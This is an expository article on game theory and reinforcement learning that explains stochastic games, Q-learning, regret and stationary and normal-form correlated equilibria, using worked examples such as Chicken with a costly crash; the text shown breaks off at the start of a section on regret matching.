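# Learning Correlated Equilibria in Stochastic Games from One's Own Payoffs

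## What are the game, the equilibrium and the feedback?

Learning in stochastic games lies between game theory and reinforcement learning. Several agents act repeatedly in a shared environment, where their combined actions determine the situation they all face next, and they change their behaviour based on what they earn. For example, suppose two fleets fish the same waters. Each season, each fleet fishes lightly or hard, and the next year's stock depends on what both did. A captain can see how plentiful the fish are and count the season's takings, but can't see the other fleet's accounts and may not know that it exists. So the captain keeps a rough estimate of what light and hard fishing are worth, corrects it slightly after every season, and uses it to choose how to fish.

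If both captains do this, they may not reach a Nash equilibrium, in which the agents choose independently and none of them gains by changing its own behaviour alone. Simple learning rules miss the Nash equilibria of many games. A correlated equilibrium is less demanding. It is a joint pattern of play in which the agents' choices may be linked and from which no agent gains by departing. Since the late 1990s, economists have had simple rules that lead to correlated equilibria in games without a changing state, and some of those rules use only an agent's own payoffs. It is much harder to determine whether similar rules work when actions also change the state, and even stating that question properly takes some definitions.

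### The game

Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953, and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, credit his paper with the first general dynamic model of a game. A stochastic game, also called a Markov game, has finite sets of agents and states, and a finite set of actions for each agent. At every stage, the agents observe the current state $s$ and choose their actions simultaneously. Agent $i$ then receives a reward $r_i(s,a)$, which depends on the state and on the joint action $a$, the list of all agents' actions. The next state is $s'$ with probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$. Formal definitions such as the one in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) add an initial state distribution and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

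The discount factor turns an endless stream of rewards into one number. Agent $i$ wants to maximise the expected value of

$$r_i(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\, r_i(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^2 r_i(s_2,a_2)+\dots$$

One can think of $\gamma$ as impatience, or as the chance that the game continues to another stage. The second reading is close to Shapley's original set-up, in which play ended with probability one. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* later dropped that assumption.

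A policy is a rule that gives the probabilities of an agent's actions. It could in principle depend on everything that has happened so far, which makes the space of policies infinite-dimensional. Much of the theory therefore works with stationary policies, which depend only on the current state and not on the date or the earlier history. We write $\pi_i(a_i\mid s)$ for the probability that agent $i$ plays $a_i$ in state $s$. Fink and Takahashi each proved in 1964 that every finite discounted stochastic game has a Nash equilibrium in stationary policies, so the restriction does not rule out equilibrium (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2022, *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*).

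### One agent's problem when the others stand still

Suppose for a moment that everyone except agent $i$ sticks to a stationary policy. Agent $i$ can then treat the others as part of the environment and average over what they do:

$$\bar r_i(s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,r_i(s,a_i,a_{-i}),\qquad \bar p_i(s'\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,p(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

Here $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone but $i$. The result is a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single agent in a changing environment. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) calls it the agent's induced decision process. Much of what follows depends on the fact that this process exists only while the other agents keep their strategies fixed.

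The value $V_i^{\pi}(s)$ is agent $i$'s expected discounted return from state $s$ onward when everybody follows the policies $\pi$. The Q-value $Q_i^{\pi}(s,a_i)$ is the same quantity when agent $i$ first plays $a_i$ and returns to its policy afterwards. The two determine each other, with $b$ running over agent $i$'s actions:

$$Q_i^{\pi}(s,a_i)=\bar r_i(s,a_i)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\bar p_i(s'\mid s,a_i)\,V_i^{\pi}(s'),\qquad V_i^{\pi}(s)=\sum_{b}Q_i^{\pi}(s,b)\,\pi_i(b\mid s).$$

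An agent that wants to do as well as possible against these fixed opponents should pick the action with the highest Q-value in every state, on the understanding that it will do so again at every later stage. That gives the Bellman equation:

$$Q_i^{*}(s,a_i)=\bar r_i(s,a_i)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\bar p_i(s'\mid s,a_i)\,\max_{a'}Q_i^{*}(s',a').$$

The equation has exactly one solution, even though the unknown Q-values appear on both sides. If two tables of Q-values differ by at most $D$ in any entry, the right-hand sides computed from them differ by at most $\gamma D$. So if we start with any table and repeatedly replace it with the right-hand side computed from it, the largest error is multiplied by at most $\gamma$ each time.

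Suppose the two fleets have a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$. When fish are plentiful, light fishing earns 3 and hard fishing earns 5, whatever the other fleet does. If either fleet fishes hard, the stock collapses and both fleets spend the next season in harbour earning nothing, after which the fish return. If the other fleet always fishes lightly, a season with plentiful fish is worth 30 (the discounted value of earning 3 every season), and a season in harbour is worth $0.9\times 30=27$. The Q-value of light fishing is then 30 and that of hard fishing is $5+0.9\times 27=29.3$, so light fishing is slightly better. If the other fleet always fishes hard, the same calculation gives 24.3 for light fishing and 26.3 for hard, so hard fishing is better. Both fleets fishing lightly is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and so is both fishing hard. The other fleet's choice doesn't affect this fleet's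 earnings in the same season, but it changes which action is better through its effect on the stock.

### Correlated equilibrium with one state

The equilibrium is easiest to define with only one state, where the agents play the same simultaneous game repeatedly. With several states, the definition extends in more than one sensible way. Agent $i$'s payoff from the joint action $a$ is $u_i(a)$.

Robert Aumann proposed correlated equilibrium in 1974. In the reading that Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, give of it, a device or referee draws a joint action from a distribution $\psi$ that everyone knows, and tells each player privately which action to take, with no word about the others' instructions. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium (CE) if obedience is always a best response to the obedience of the rest. As a formula: for every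 player $i$ and every pair of actions $j$ and $k$,

$$\sum_{a:\,a_i=j}\psi(a)\,\big[u_i(k,a_{-i})-u_i(a)\big]\le 0.$$

The sum runs over the cases in which the device recommends $j$ to player $i$, and the bracket is what the player would gain in each case by playing $k$ instead. A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the recommendations are independent, so a player learns nothing about the others' recommendations from their own.

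The usual illustration is the game of Chicken. Two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each can yield or dare. The row driver's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Other yields | Other dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Dare** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In two Nash equilibria, one driver dares and the other yields. In a third, both randomise. If the other driver yields with probability $y$, a driver's expected payoff is $6y+2(1-y)$ from yielding and $7y$ from daring. The two are equal at $y=2/3$, where each is 14/3, or about 4.67. In this equilibrium the drivers crash one time in nine.

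Now suppose a device picks, with probability 1/3 each, mutual yielding and the two outcomes where one driver dares and the other yields. It never picks the crash. Each driver gets $(6+2+7)/3=5$ on average, and neither gains by disobeying if the other obeys. A driver told to yield knows that the other was told to yield or dare with equal probability, so yielding gives $(6+2)/2=4$ on average and daring gives $(7+0)/2=3.5$. A driver told to dare knows that the other was told to yield, so daring gives 7 and yielding gives 6.

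No lottery over the Nash equilibria could do as well as the device, which gives the drivers a total payoff of 10. The total is 9 in each lopsided equilibrium and 28/3 in the mixed one. A different device can do slightly better. Let $a$ be the probability that both drivers yield, $b$ the probability of each lopsided outcome and $c$ the probability of a crash. The two obedience conditions then reduce to $a\le 2b$ and $2c\le b$, and the best symmetric arrangement has $a=1/2$, $b=1/4$ and $c=0$. It gives each driver 5.25 and leaves a driver told to yield indifferent between obeying and daring.

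The conditions in this calculation are linear, as they are for every finite game. The correlated equilibria of a finite game therefore form a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid defined by finitely many linear inequalities, whereas the Nash equilibria are the solutions of a fixed-point problem and may be scattered. Hart and Mas-Colell give this as one reason not to expect simple adaptive rules to find Nash equilibria in every game. Their other reason is that players who respond to a common history can correlate their choices through it, so after a while one should not expect those choices to be independent. The shared history also means that the players don't need a referee to correlate their choices.

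A weaker notion often comes up alongside this one. In a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), a player decides whether to depart before hearing the recommendation, and the only available departure is to commit to one fixed action. For every player $i$ and every action $k$,

$$\sum_{a}\psi(a)\,\big[u_i(k,a_{-i})-u_i(a)\big]\le 0.$$

Every CE is a CCE. With two actions each, as in Chicken, the converse also holds, because a commitment to dare changes a driver's behaviour only where the recommendation was to yield. With three actions, the converse can fail. An example is rock-paper-scissors, where a win pays 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, with a device that chooses among the three ties with equal probability. Each player gets 0, and no fixed action would get more than 0 against an opponent who plays all three equally often, so this is a CCE. It is not a CE, because a player who hears "rock" knows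 that the other player heard "rock" too, and can win for certain with paper. Sensible players probably wouldn't follow such recommendations for long, which is a good reason to want CE rather than just CCE.

### Regret

These inequalities describe a distribution, and a learner has only a history. Regret connects the two. After $T$ rounds, with $a^t$ for the joint action in round $t$, player $i$'s external regret is

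$$\max_{k}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_i(k,a_{-i}^t)-u_i(a^t)\big],$$

the amount by which the best single action, played throughout, would have beaten what the player actually did. Swap regret allows a more discriminating sort of hindsight. In the example that Blum and Mansour, in *From External to Internal Regret*, use, an investor reflects that every purchase of IBM should have been a purchase of Microsoft. Formally, one takes any function $F$ that replaces each action by some action (possibly the same one), and computes

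$$\max_{F}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_i(F(a_i^t),a_{-i}^t)-u_i(a^t)\big].$$

A fixed action is one such function, so swap regret is never smaller than external regret, and it can be far larger. If two players both play rock, then paper, then scissors, and keep repeating this cycle, each has no external regret at the end of each cycle, but each player's swap regret grows by 1 every round.

Dividing either sum by $T$ and grouping the rounds by joint action gives the left-hand side of the corresponding equilibrium condition, with the observed frequencies of joint actions in place of $\psi$. This is nearly all of the proof that links regret to equilibrium. The lecture notes *Algorithmic Game Theory* (2020) show that if every player's external regret is at most $\varepsilon T$, the record of play is a CCE up to an error of $\varepsilon$. Blum and Mansour state that if no player's swap regret exceeds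 $R$, the record of play is a CE up to an error of $R/T$. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that the average regret for not having replaced $j$ by $k$ vanishes, for all players and all pairs of actions, if and only if the frequencies of joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria.

The frequencies approach the set of equilibria, but they need not settle on any one equilibrium. They are frequencies of past play, so the theorem does not determine what the players will do next.

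Regret is useful because one player can keep it low without any cooperation. In 1957 James Hannan showed that a rule exists whose average external regret goes to zero however the other players behave. Hart and Mas-Colell construct a rule that does the same for pairwise regrets, provided only that the players randomise independently of each other in each round, given the history. Neither rule requires the opponents to be stationary, rational or learning.

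### What an agent gets to see

To compute regret a player needs to know what the other actions would have earned, and how hard that is depends on the feedback.

In the setting with the most feedback, every agent sees all agents' actions and rewards. Each agent can then estimate the entire game, including the others' payoffs, and compute an equilibrium of the estimated game. Agents that use the same data and method may arrive at the same equilibrium.

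If the others' rewards are hidden but their actions remain visible, an agent can no longer work out the others' incentives directly. It can still judge its own alternatives if it knows or has learned its own payoff function. For example, a driver who saw both drivers yield can look up that daring would have given a payoff of 7. A rule that does not use the others' payoff functions is called uncoupled. The main procedure of Hart and Mas-Colell is uncoupled because it needs only the player's own payoff matrix and the history of everyone's actions.

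With own-payoff feedback, the agent observes only the state, its own action and its own realised reward. The driver who yielded and received 6 never learns what reward daring would have brought in that round, and can only estimate it from other rounds in which he dared. Blum and Mansour, in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, compare this to the drive to work, where a commuter learns the travel time on the route taken but not on the others. One practical advantage of this limited feedback is that the agent can keep a smaller table. With ten agents and two actions each, a table of joint actions needs 1,024 entries per state, while a table of the agent's own actions needs two.

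Observing one's own payoffs is also enough to learn correlated equilibria in a one-state game. Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* describes players who know their own set of actions and the payoffs they have received so far, but not their own payoff function or how many other players there are. Under its procedure, every limit point of the frequencies of play is a correlated equilibrium.

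The literature has no settled vocabulary for these arrangements. Ozdaglar and colleagues sort the cases partly by what the agent knows about the rules of the game, and call the one with the least information the minimal-information setting. Learning in that setting is called "radically uncoupled". Yorulmaz and colleagues use the same term and add that the agents cannot communicate or share random numbers while they learn. Shared random numbers would make a large difference, because a coin that everyone can see is already a simple correlating device. In the paper by Yorulmaz and colleagues, "full feedback" means that after each episode the agent sees the exact Q-value of each of its own actions in each state, but nothing about anyone else's.

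### Running averages and Q-learning

How does an agent turn a trickle of rewards into estimates worth acting on? The basic device is the running average. Suppose a driver always yields, in traffic that yields and dares at fixed rates, and wants to know what yielding pays on average. There is no need to store all the payoffs $y_0,y_1,y_2,\dots$ It is enough to keep one number $x$ and correct it each time:

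$$x_{k+1}=x_k+\frac{1}{k+1}\,(y_k-x_k).$$

If the payoffs are 6, 2 and 6, the estimate is 6, then 4, then 4.67. Each correction is a fraction of the difference between the new payoff and the previous estimate, and that fraction gets smaller as more payoffs arrive.

This is the simplest case of stochastic approximation. The driver is in effect solving the equation $\mathbb{E}[y]-x=0$ without ever seeing $\mathbb{E}[y]$, only noisy samples of it. More generally, suppose that one wants a point where $F(x)=x$ and can observe $F(x)$ only with an error $\omega$ that is zero on average given everything that came before. One then takes steps

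$$x_{k+1}=x_k+\alpha_k\big(F(x_k)-x_k+\omega_k\big)$$

with step sizes $\alpha_k$ that shrink, though slowly enough that the estimate can still travel as far as it needs to. Early steps are large and carry $x$ toward the solution. Later steps are small, and over many of them the errors cancel.

The Bellman equation has just this form. It asks for a table of Q-values that its own right-hand side leaves unchanged. An agent that knew $\bar r_i$ and $\bar p_i$ could compute that right-hand side and iterate. An agent that knows neither still gets a sample at every stage: it was in state $s$, it played $a$, it received $r$, and the next state turned out to be $s'$. Q-learning, which Watkins and Dayan analysed in 1992, puts the sample where the average should be:

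$$q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\; q(s,a)+\beta\,\Big[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}q(s',a')-q(s,a)\Big].$$

This is a Bellman update. Suppose a captain currently values light fishing at 20 when fish are plentiful, and the best action in that state at 25. A season of light fishing earns 3, and the fish are still plentiful afterwards. The sample is then $3+0.9\times 25=25.5$, and with a step size of 0.1 the estimate moves from 20 to 20.55. All other entries stay the same. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) explains that classical dynamic programming needs the model and revises every state and action in each sweep, while a method such as Q-learning needs only observed transitions and revises one entry at a time. Such methods have a slower guaranteed rate of convergence.

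For a single agent in a fixed environment, the Q-learning table converges with probability one to the solution of the Bellman equation, provided that the step sizes are suitable and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Ozdaglar and colleagues present an argument for this from a 1994 paper by John Tsitsiklis, which relies on the shrinking factor $\gamma$. Suppose that no entry of the table is ever off by more than $D$. Then every sample is within $\gamma D$ of the right answer, apart from noise that averages out, so the whole table eventually comes to within little more than $\gamma D$. This makes later samples more accurate, so the error falls toward $\gamma^2 D$, and so on.

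All of this assumes that the equation the agent is trying to solve stays fixed. If the other agents also learn, $\bar r_i$ and $\bar p_i$ change whenever their policies do, and so does the equation. In the fishing example, a captain who has spent years beside a restrained fleet will have estimates close to 30 for light fishing and 29.3 for hard. If the other fleet then turns to hard fishing, the correct values become 24.3 and 26.3, so hard fishing is now better. But the captain's estimates still mostly reflect the old years, and the smaller the learning steps have become, the longer they take to adjust. When the captain finally switches to hard fishing, the other fleet's problem changes too.

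Such a chase doesn't always die out. Ozdaglar and colleagues cite several papers from the 1990s in which the non-stationarity kept learners from converging. They also point out that learners can fail to converge even without a changing state. If two players of a single zero-sum game each average the payoffs of their own actions and play whichever action looks best, they aren't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

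Regret-based rules avoid this difficulty because they never assume that the opponents stand still. But they rely on hindsight, which is simple only when there is one state. A driver who wonders how daring would have turned out last Tuesday can hold the other driver's choice fixed and consider a single payoff, but a captain who wonders how ten years of light fishing would have turned out has to imagine a different sequence of stocks. Yorulmaz and colleagues explain that an alternative policy leads to a different distribution over future states, which also depends on the other agents' policies, and that the agent doesn't know those policies, which keep changing. Some of the seasons in the captain's comparison never took place, so the captain has no record of what the other fleet would have done in them.

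## What is a correlated equilibrium when actions also change the state?

In a one-state game, a driver told to yield only has to compare the immediate payoffs of yielding and daring. When actions also change the state, the driver must also consider which state each choice may lead to and what the device will recommend there. The usual definition handles this by allowing the device's recommendations to depend on the state.

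Suppose the referee, like the agents, observes the current state $s$, and at every stage draws a joint action $a$ from a fixed distribution $\pi(\cdot\mid s)$. As before, the agents know the distribution, but each hears only its own part of the draw. The joint policy $\pi$ is a stationary correlated equilibrium if, from every state, each agent does best by always obeying as long as the others obey. To check this, we can ignore almost all of the many ways an agent could disobey. For example, an agent could reject the advice to yield, but only at even-numbered stages, or only after three recommendations to dare.

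### Obedience as a decision problem

Hakami and Dehghan (2014), in *Learning Stationary Correlated Equilibria in Constrained General-Sum Stochastic Games*, look at the game from the position of one agent whose opponents all obey. In state $s$ the agent hears the recommendation $j$, from which it can work out how likely each combination of the others' actions is:

$$\pi(a_{-i}\mid s,j)=\frac{\pi(j,a_{-i}\mid s)}{\sum_{b_{-i}}\pi(j,b_{-i}\mid s)}.$$

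If the agent plays $k$, these probabilities determine its expected reward and the chance of each next state, where the referee makes a fresh draw. Earlier recommendations are irrelevant because each draw depends only on the current state. So the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process whose states are the pairs $(s,j)$.

The one-shot deviation principle holds for such processes. A policy is optimal if the agent can't gain, in any state, by departing from it for one stage and then returning to it for good, because the policy's values then satisfy the Bellman optimality equation. To test obedience, we therefore need to check only one-stage departures.

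This test uses Q-values for joint actions:

$$Q_i^{\pi}(s,a)=r_i(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V_i^{\pi}(s'),\qquad V_i^{\pi}(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,Q_i^{\pi}(s,a).$$

The policy $\pi$ is a stationary CE if, for every agent $i$, every state $s$ and every pair of actions $j$ and $k$,

$$\sum_{a:\,a_i=j}\pi(a\mid s)\,\big[Q_i^{\pi}(s,(k,a_{-i}))-Q_i^{\pi}(s,a)\big]\le 0.$$

This is the obedience condition of the one-state game, with Q-values in place of payoffs. Hakami and Dehghan suggest thinking of each state as an auxiliary one-stage game whose payoffs include expected future payoffs. The device's recommendations must form a correlated equilibrium in each of these games. If the device also draws the agents' actions independently in every state, the result is a stationary Nash equilibrium.

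### Chicken with a costly crash

Let state $G$ be the game of Chicken with the same payoffs as before. If both drivers dare, the game moves to state $B$, where both cars are in the garage and each driver gets 0 for one stage, whatever they do. The game then returns to $G$. After any other outcome in $G$, the game stays there. The discount factor is 0.9.

Take the device that recommends mutual yielding and the two lopsided outcomes with probability 1/3 each. Obedient drivers never crash and earn 5 per stage on average, so

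$$V(G)=\frac{5}{1-0.9}=50,\qquad V(B)=0+0.9\times 50=45.$$

The Q-values of a driver in state $G$ are then:

| | Other yields | Other dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 6 + 0.9 × 50 = 51 | 2 + 0.9 × 50 = 47 |
| **Dare** | 7 + 0.9 × 50 = 52 | 0 + 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 |

For a driver told to yield, obeying is worth $(51+47)/2=49$ and disobeying $(52+40.5)/2=46.25$. For a driver told to dare, obeying is worth 52 and disobeying 51. Obeying is better in both cases, so the device is a stationary CE. A driver told to yield gains 2.75 by obeying, compared with only 0.5 in the one-state game.

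The difference comes from the stage in the garage, which costs each driver $0.9\times(50-45)=4.5$. Because drivers have more to fear from a crash, a device can recommend mutual yielding more often without tempting them to dare. Let it do so with probability $a$, and recommend each lopsided outcome with probability $b=(1-a)/2$. Each driver's average payoff per stage is $6a+9b=4.5+1.5a$, so $V(G)=45+15a$. By daring when told to yield, a driver gains 1 if the other yields. If the other dares, the driver loses 2 immediately and $0.9\,[V(G)-V(B)]=0.09\,V(G)$ from the stage in the garage. Obedience therefore requires

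$$a\le b\,\big[2+0.09\,V(G)\big]=\frac{1-a}{2}\,(6.05+1.35a),$$

which is the same as $1.35a^2+6.7a-6.05\le 0$. The largest possible $a$ is about 0.78, compared with 0.5 in the one-state game, and each driver averages 5.67 per stage instead of 5.25. Recommending an occasional crash would not allow a larger $a$, because it would use up probability and lower the value of $G$.

### The values depend on the device

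The calculation gave a quadratic because $V(G)$ depends on $a$. The obedience conditions are no longer linear in the device's probabilities, because the Q-values we use to test the device also depend on those probabilities.

Hakami and Dehghan write this circle as three repeated updates. The first computes state values from the current device and Q-values, the second computes new Q-values from those state values, and the third finds a device that is a correlated equilibrium for the new Q-values. In Chicken, we can choose the largest symmetric weight on mutual yielding each time. With the values of the 1/3 device, where $V(G)=50$, the largest weight is 0.765. A device with that weight raises $V(G)$ to about 56.5, which increases the loss from a crash and allows a weight of 0.780. Further updates barely change the numbers. A stationary CE is a point that these updates leave unchanged, but the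 definition doesn't guarantee that they converge in other games.

The circularity also means that the equilibrium set loses its convenient shape. *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (D'Andrea and Light, 2026) shows this with an investment game. Two agents each receive 1 per stage in a good state and 0 in a bad one, and investing costs the investor 1/2. From the bad state, the chance of reaching the good state is 1/3 times the number of agents that invest. The good state lasts another stage with probability 3/4 whatever the agents do, so investing there is a waste. With a discount factor of 0.8, an agent in the bad state prefers to invest exactly when the other invests with probability below 1/2. So there are three stationary Nash equilibria: only agent 1 invests, only agent 2 invests, or each invests with probability 1/2.

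Correlation doesn't add any other equilibrium investment probabilities in this game, because the two agents' contributions to the rewards and transition probabilities add together. Suppose that on every visit to the bad state, a device tosses a coin to choose between "only agent 1 invests" and "each invests half the time". Agent 1 then invests with probability 3/4 and agent 2 with probability 1/4. Agent 2 would rather not invest at all, so this mixture of two equilibria is not an equilibrium. In a one-state game, a mixture of correlated equilibria is always a correlated equilibrium. D'Andrea and Light propose a looser notion, Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium, partly because there is no particular reason to expect learning rules to end at one of these three points.

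### Committing in advance

A coarse version requires less of the device. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) defines a joint policy $\pi$ as a stationary CCE if no agent gains by committing at the start to a policy of its own and ignoring every recommendation. The paper measures this gain from the game's initial distribution over states, and calls the equilibrium "perfect" if no agent gains from any starting state. Without that stronger condition, a device can recommend foolish actions in states that obedient agents never reach, and these recommendations can act as threats that keep the agents obedient.

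The CE inequalities apply in every state, so a stationary CE is a perfect stationary CCE. The converse holds in one-state games where each agent has two actions, but it fails with more states because an agent that commits in advance gives up the device's recommendations in every state.

For example, a game could alternate between Chicken and a matching game, whatever the agents do. In the matching game, each agent gets 4 if both choose the same one of two actions, and 0 otherwise. The device always recommends mutual yielding in Chicken, and in the matching game it tosses a coin to pick an action and recommends it to both agents. This is not a CE, since a driver told to yield gains 1 by daring, with no later consequences. But an agent that ignores the device altogether will match only half the time. Over a stage of Chicken followed by a matching stage, it gets at most $7+0.9\times 2=8.8$,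 while an obedient agent gets $6+0.9\times 4=9.6$. If the matching stage comes first, the totals are 8.3 and 9.4. So the device is a perfect stationary CCE even though either driver could profit from disobeying it in Chicken. This is a serious weakness for predicting what sensible agents will do, because a real driver can disobey the device in Chicken and still follow it in the matching game.

### Devices with a clock

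A nonstationary Markov policy can depend on the stage number $h$ as well as the state. The device then uses a distribution $\pi_h(\cdot\mid s)$ for each stage, and the definitions of CE and CCE still apply, with separate values for each stage.

A known last stage removes the circularity. Nothing follows that stage, so its Q-values are just the rewards, and one can choose a correlated equilibrium in each state. The resulting values determine the Q-values one stage earlier, and backward induction repeats this step until it reaches the start. In Chicken, suppose we again choose the largest symmetric weight on mutual yielding at each stage. At the last stage, the weight is 0.5 and a driver expects 5.25. One stage earlier, a crash would reduce each driver's future payoff by $0.9\times 5.25=4.725$, which allows a weight of 0.771. The stage before that allows 0.780, very close to the stationary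 answer.

A discounted game with no last stage can be truncated with little error. Daskalakis and colleagues stop after $\log(1/\varepsilon)/(1-\gamma)$ stages for an error of $\varepsilon$, with values scaled to lie between −1 and 1. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is about 46 stages. If the game is known, backward induction then efficiently computes an approximate nonstationary equilibrium, whereas even an approximate stationary CCE is PPAD-hard to compute. To play the nonstationary equilibrium, the agents need a shared clock and a separate set of recommendations for each of the 46 stages.

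Consider a game with a last stage, where the device's recommendations depend only on the stage and the state. Ni, Maddux and Kamgarpour (2025), in *On characterization and existence of constrained correlated equilibria in Markov games*, prove that to find out whether an agent can profit from disobeying, it is enough to check deterministic rules that turn the current stage, state and recommendation into an action. An agent that also remembers the full history and randomises can't do any better. This refutes an earlier conjecture that checking only such rules would give a weaker equilibrium.

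### Hearing the whole policy at once

So far, agents have received each recommendation only when they need it. A mediator could instead draw a complete policy for every agent and tell each agent its whole policy before play, as a traffic coordinator might send each vehicle its full routing instructions before departure. The stochastic game then becomes a very large one-stage game in which each action is an entire policy. A normal-form correlated equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium of this one-stage game. In the coarse version, each agent decides whether to commit to a policy of its own before seeing any of the recommended one.

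Brown (2022), in *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games*, compares the coarse version with equilibria in which the agents receive their recommendations stage by stage. In games with a last stage, every stage-by-stage equilibrium is also a normal-form CCE, because committing to a fixed policy amounts to replacing every recommendation in a given state and stage with the same action, and a stage-by-stage CE already rules out any gain from that.

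But a stage-by-stage CE need not be a normal-form CE, because players who know their later recommendations in advance may gain by deviating earlier. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Player 1 can stop and take 5/4, or continue to a second stage where both players choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. They get nothing if they go to different concerts. At Bach, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1, and at Stravinsky the payoffs are reversed. If a device sends both to the same concert, chosen by a fair coin, player 1 gets 3/2 on average by continuing, so player 1 should continue. But if player 1 sees the whole policy in advance and it contains "Stravinsky", continuing is worth only 1, so player 1 should stop.

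Anagnostides and colleagues solve this by using a constant-expectation correlated equilibrium at each step of backward induction, meaning one in which an agent that obeys expects the same payoff whatever the recommendation. If the device also draws its recommendations independently across stages and states, an agent that sees future recommendations learns nothing that would make it avoid a future state. Not every game needs this precaution. In Chicken, the 1/3 device gives a driver 4 on average when it recommends yielding and 7 when it recommends daring, but both are better than a stage in the garage, so even a driver who knows all of its future recommendations will obey.

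Anagnostides and colleagues also give the first algorithm for normal-form correlated equilibria in games with a last stage that runs in time polynomial in the size of the game and in $1/\varepsilon$, for a fixed number of players. With $S$ states, $H$ stages, at most $A$ actions per player and $n$ players, the running time grows as $S(AH/\varepsilon)^{O(n)}$, which makes the algorithm impractical when there are many players. They prove that the problem is PPAD-hard if the number of players can grow, at least when the recommendations are independent across states. The algorithm is centralised and requires a full description of the game, so it leaves open how agents who see only their own payoffs could find such an equilibrium.

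### When do these equilibria exist?

Every finite discounted game has a stationary CE and a stationary CCE, because the stationary Nash equilibrium that Fink and Takahashi proved to exist is also both of these. *A Direct Proof of the Existense of Correlated Equilibrium Policies* (Greenwald and Zinkevich, 2005) gives a separate fixed-point proof to motivate an algorithm that searches for the fixed point.

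Correlation is more helpful when there are infinitely many states. *N–Person Stochastic Games*, a survey chapter by Nowak, presents a theorem of Nowak and Raghavan that discounted games with very general state spaces and suitably continuous rewards and transitions always have a stationary correlated equilibrium that needs only public signals. At each stage, all players see the same random number and use it to choose among Nash equilibria of the auxiliary game. This lets them achieve any average of those equilibria's payoffs, so the set of achievable payoffs is convex, as the fixed-point argument requires.

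Existence is also harder to prove when players care about their long-run average payoff instead of a discounted sum. By the late 1990s Nicolas Vieille had proved that two-player games have Nash equilibria in this setting, but extending the proof to more players looked difficult. Solan and Vohra (1999), in *Correlated Equilibrium, Public Signalling and Absorbing Games*, proved that a correlated equilibrium over whole strategies exists for any number of players in absorbing games, where play repeats until some combination of actions ends it. In one of their examples, three players can each quit or continue, and all get 0 if nobody ever quits. A device picks one player at random to quit immediately. That player gets 1, and the other two get 3 and 0. A player who wasn't picked expects 1.5 by continuing and 0.5 by quitting, so all three obey, and each expects 4/3 before the draw.

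*Correlated Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Solan and Vieille, 2002) extended the existence of correlated equilibria to every stochastic game with finitely many players, states and actions, using a device that sends signals at every stage. The device is autonomous, meaning that its signals may depend on its own earlier signals but not on the states or actions. For the subclass of positive recursive games, Solan and Vieille found a simpler device that draws its signals from the same distribution at every stage.

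*Rationality and Extensive Form Correlated Equilibria in Stochastic Games* (Solan, 2000) describes a device that advises players without observing the game. At each stage, it sends each player a list with a recommended action for every possible history, and the player looks up the entry for what has happened. At the next stage, the device reveals everyone's previous lists, so the players can immediately spot and punish anyone who disobeyed. Solan proves that such devices can support every payoff for which no player would gain from a deviation followed by permanent punishment. *Characterization of correlated equilibria in stochastic games* (Solan, 2001) shows that even devices that observe play and exchange messages with the players support no additional equilibrium payoffs.

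The timing of the signals does matter, as a two-stage game of Solan's shows. Player 1 chooses a row and player 2 a column:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 2 |
| **B** | second stage | 0, 0 | 1, −4 |

In the second stage, player 2 alone chooses between the payoffs (3, −1) and (0, −2). If the device can send signals only before play, the only correlated equilibrium payoff is (1, 0). Now suppose the device recommends L to player 2, and recommends T to player 1 with probability 0.6 and B otherwise. If the game reaches the second stage, the device tells player 2 what it recommended to player 1. Player 2 then chooses (3, −1) if player 1 obeyed and (0, −2) if not. The expected payoffs are 1.8 and 0.2, so both players do better than before. Player 2 must not learn player 1's recommendation before choosing between L and R, because if it were T, player 2 would then switch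 to R. But player 2 must learn it afterward to know whether the device had recommended B.

This arrangement relies on a threat that player 2 would not want to carry out, since punishing player 1 means accepting −2 instead of −1. It also requires player 2 to remember the first stage. A stationary CE as defined above allows neither, because obeying its recommendations must be worthwhile in every state and the recommendations depend only on the current state.

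## How can players of a one-state game reach correlated equilibrium from their own payoffs?

Whoever builds one of the devices in the previous section needs to know the game. Players in a one-state game can do without a device. If each of them follows a simple rule called regret matching, which Hart and Mas-Colell published in 2000, the record of their play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. The original rule requires players to see each other's actions, but a modified version a year later removed that requirement by replacing each player's true regrets with estimates.

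### Regret matching

After $t$ rounds, player $i$ computes the average gain from having played $k$ every time it actually played $j$:

$$D_t(j,k)=\frac1t\sum_{\tau\le t:\,a_i^\tau=j}\big[u_i(k,a_{-i}^\tau)-u_i(a^\tau)\big].$$

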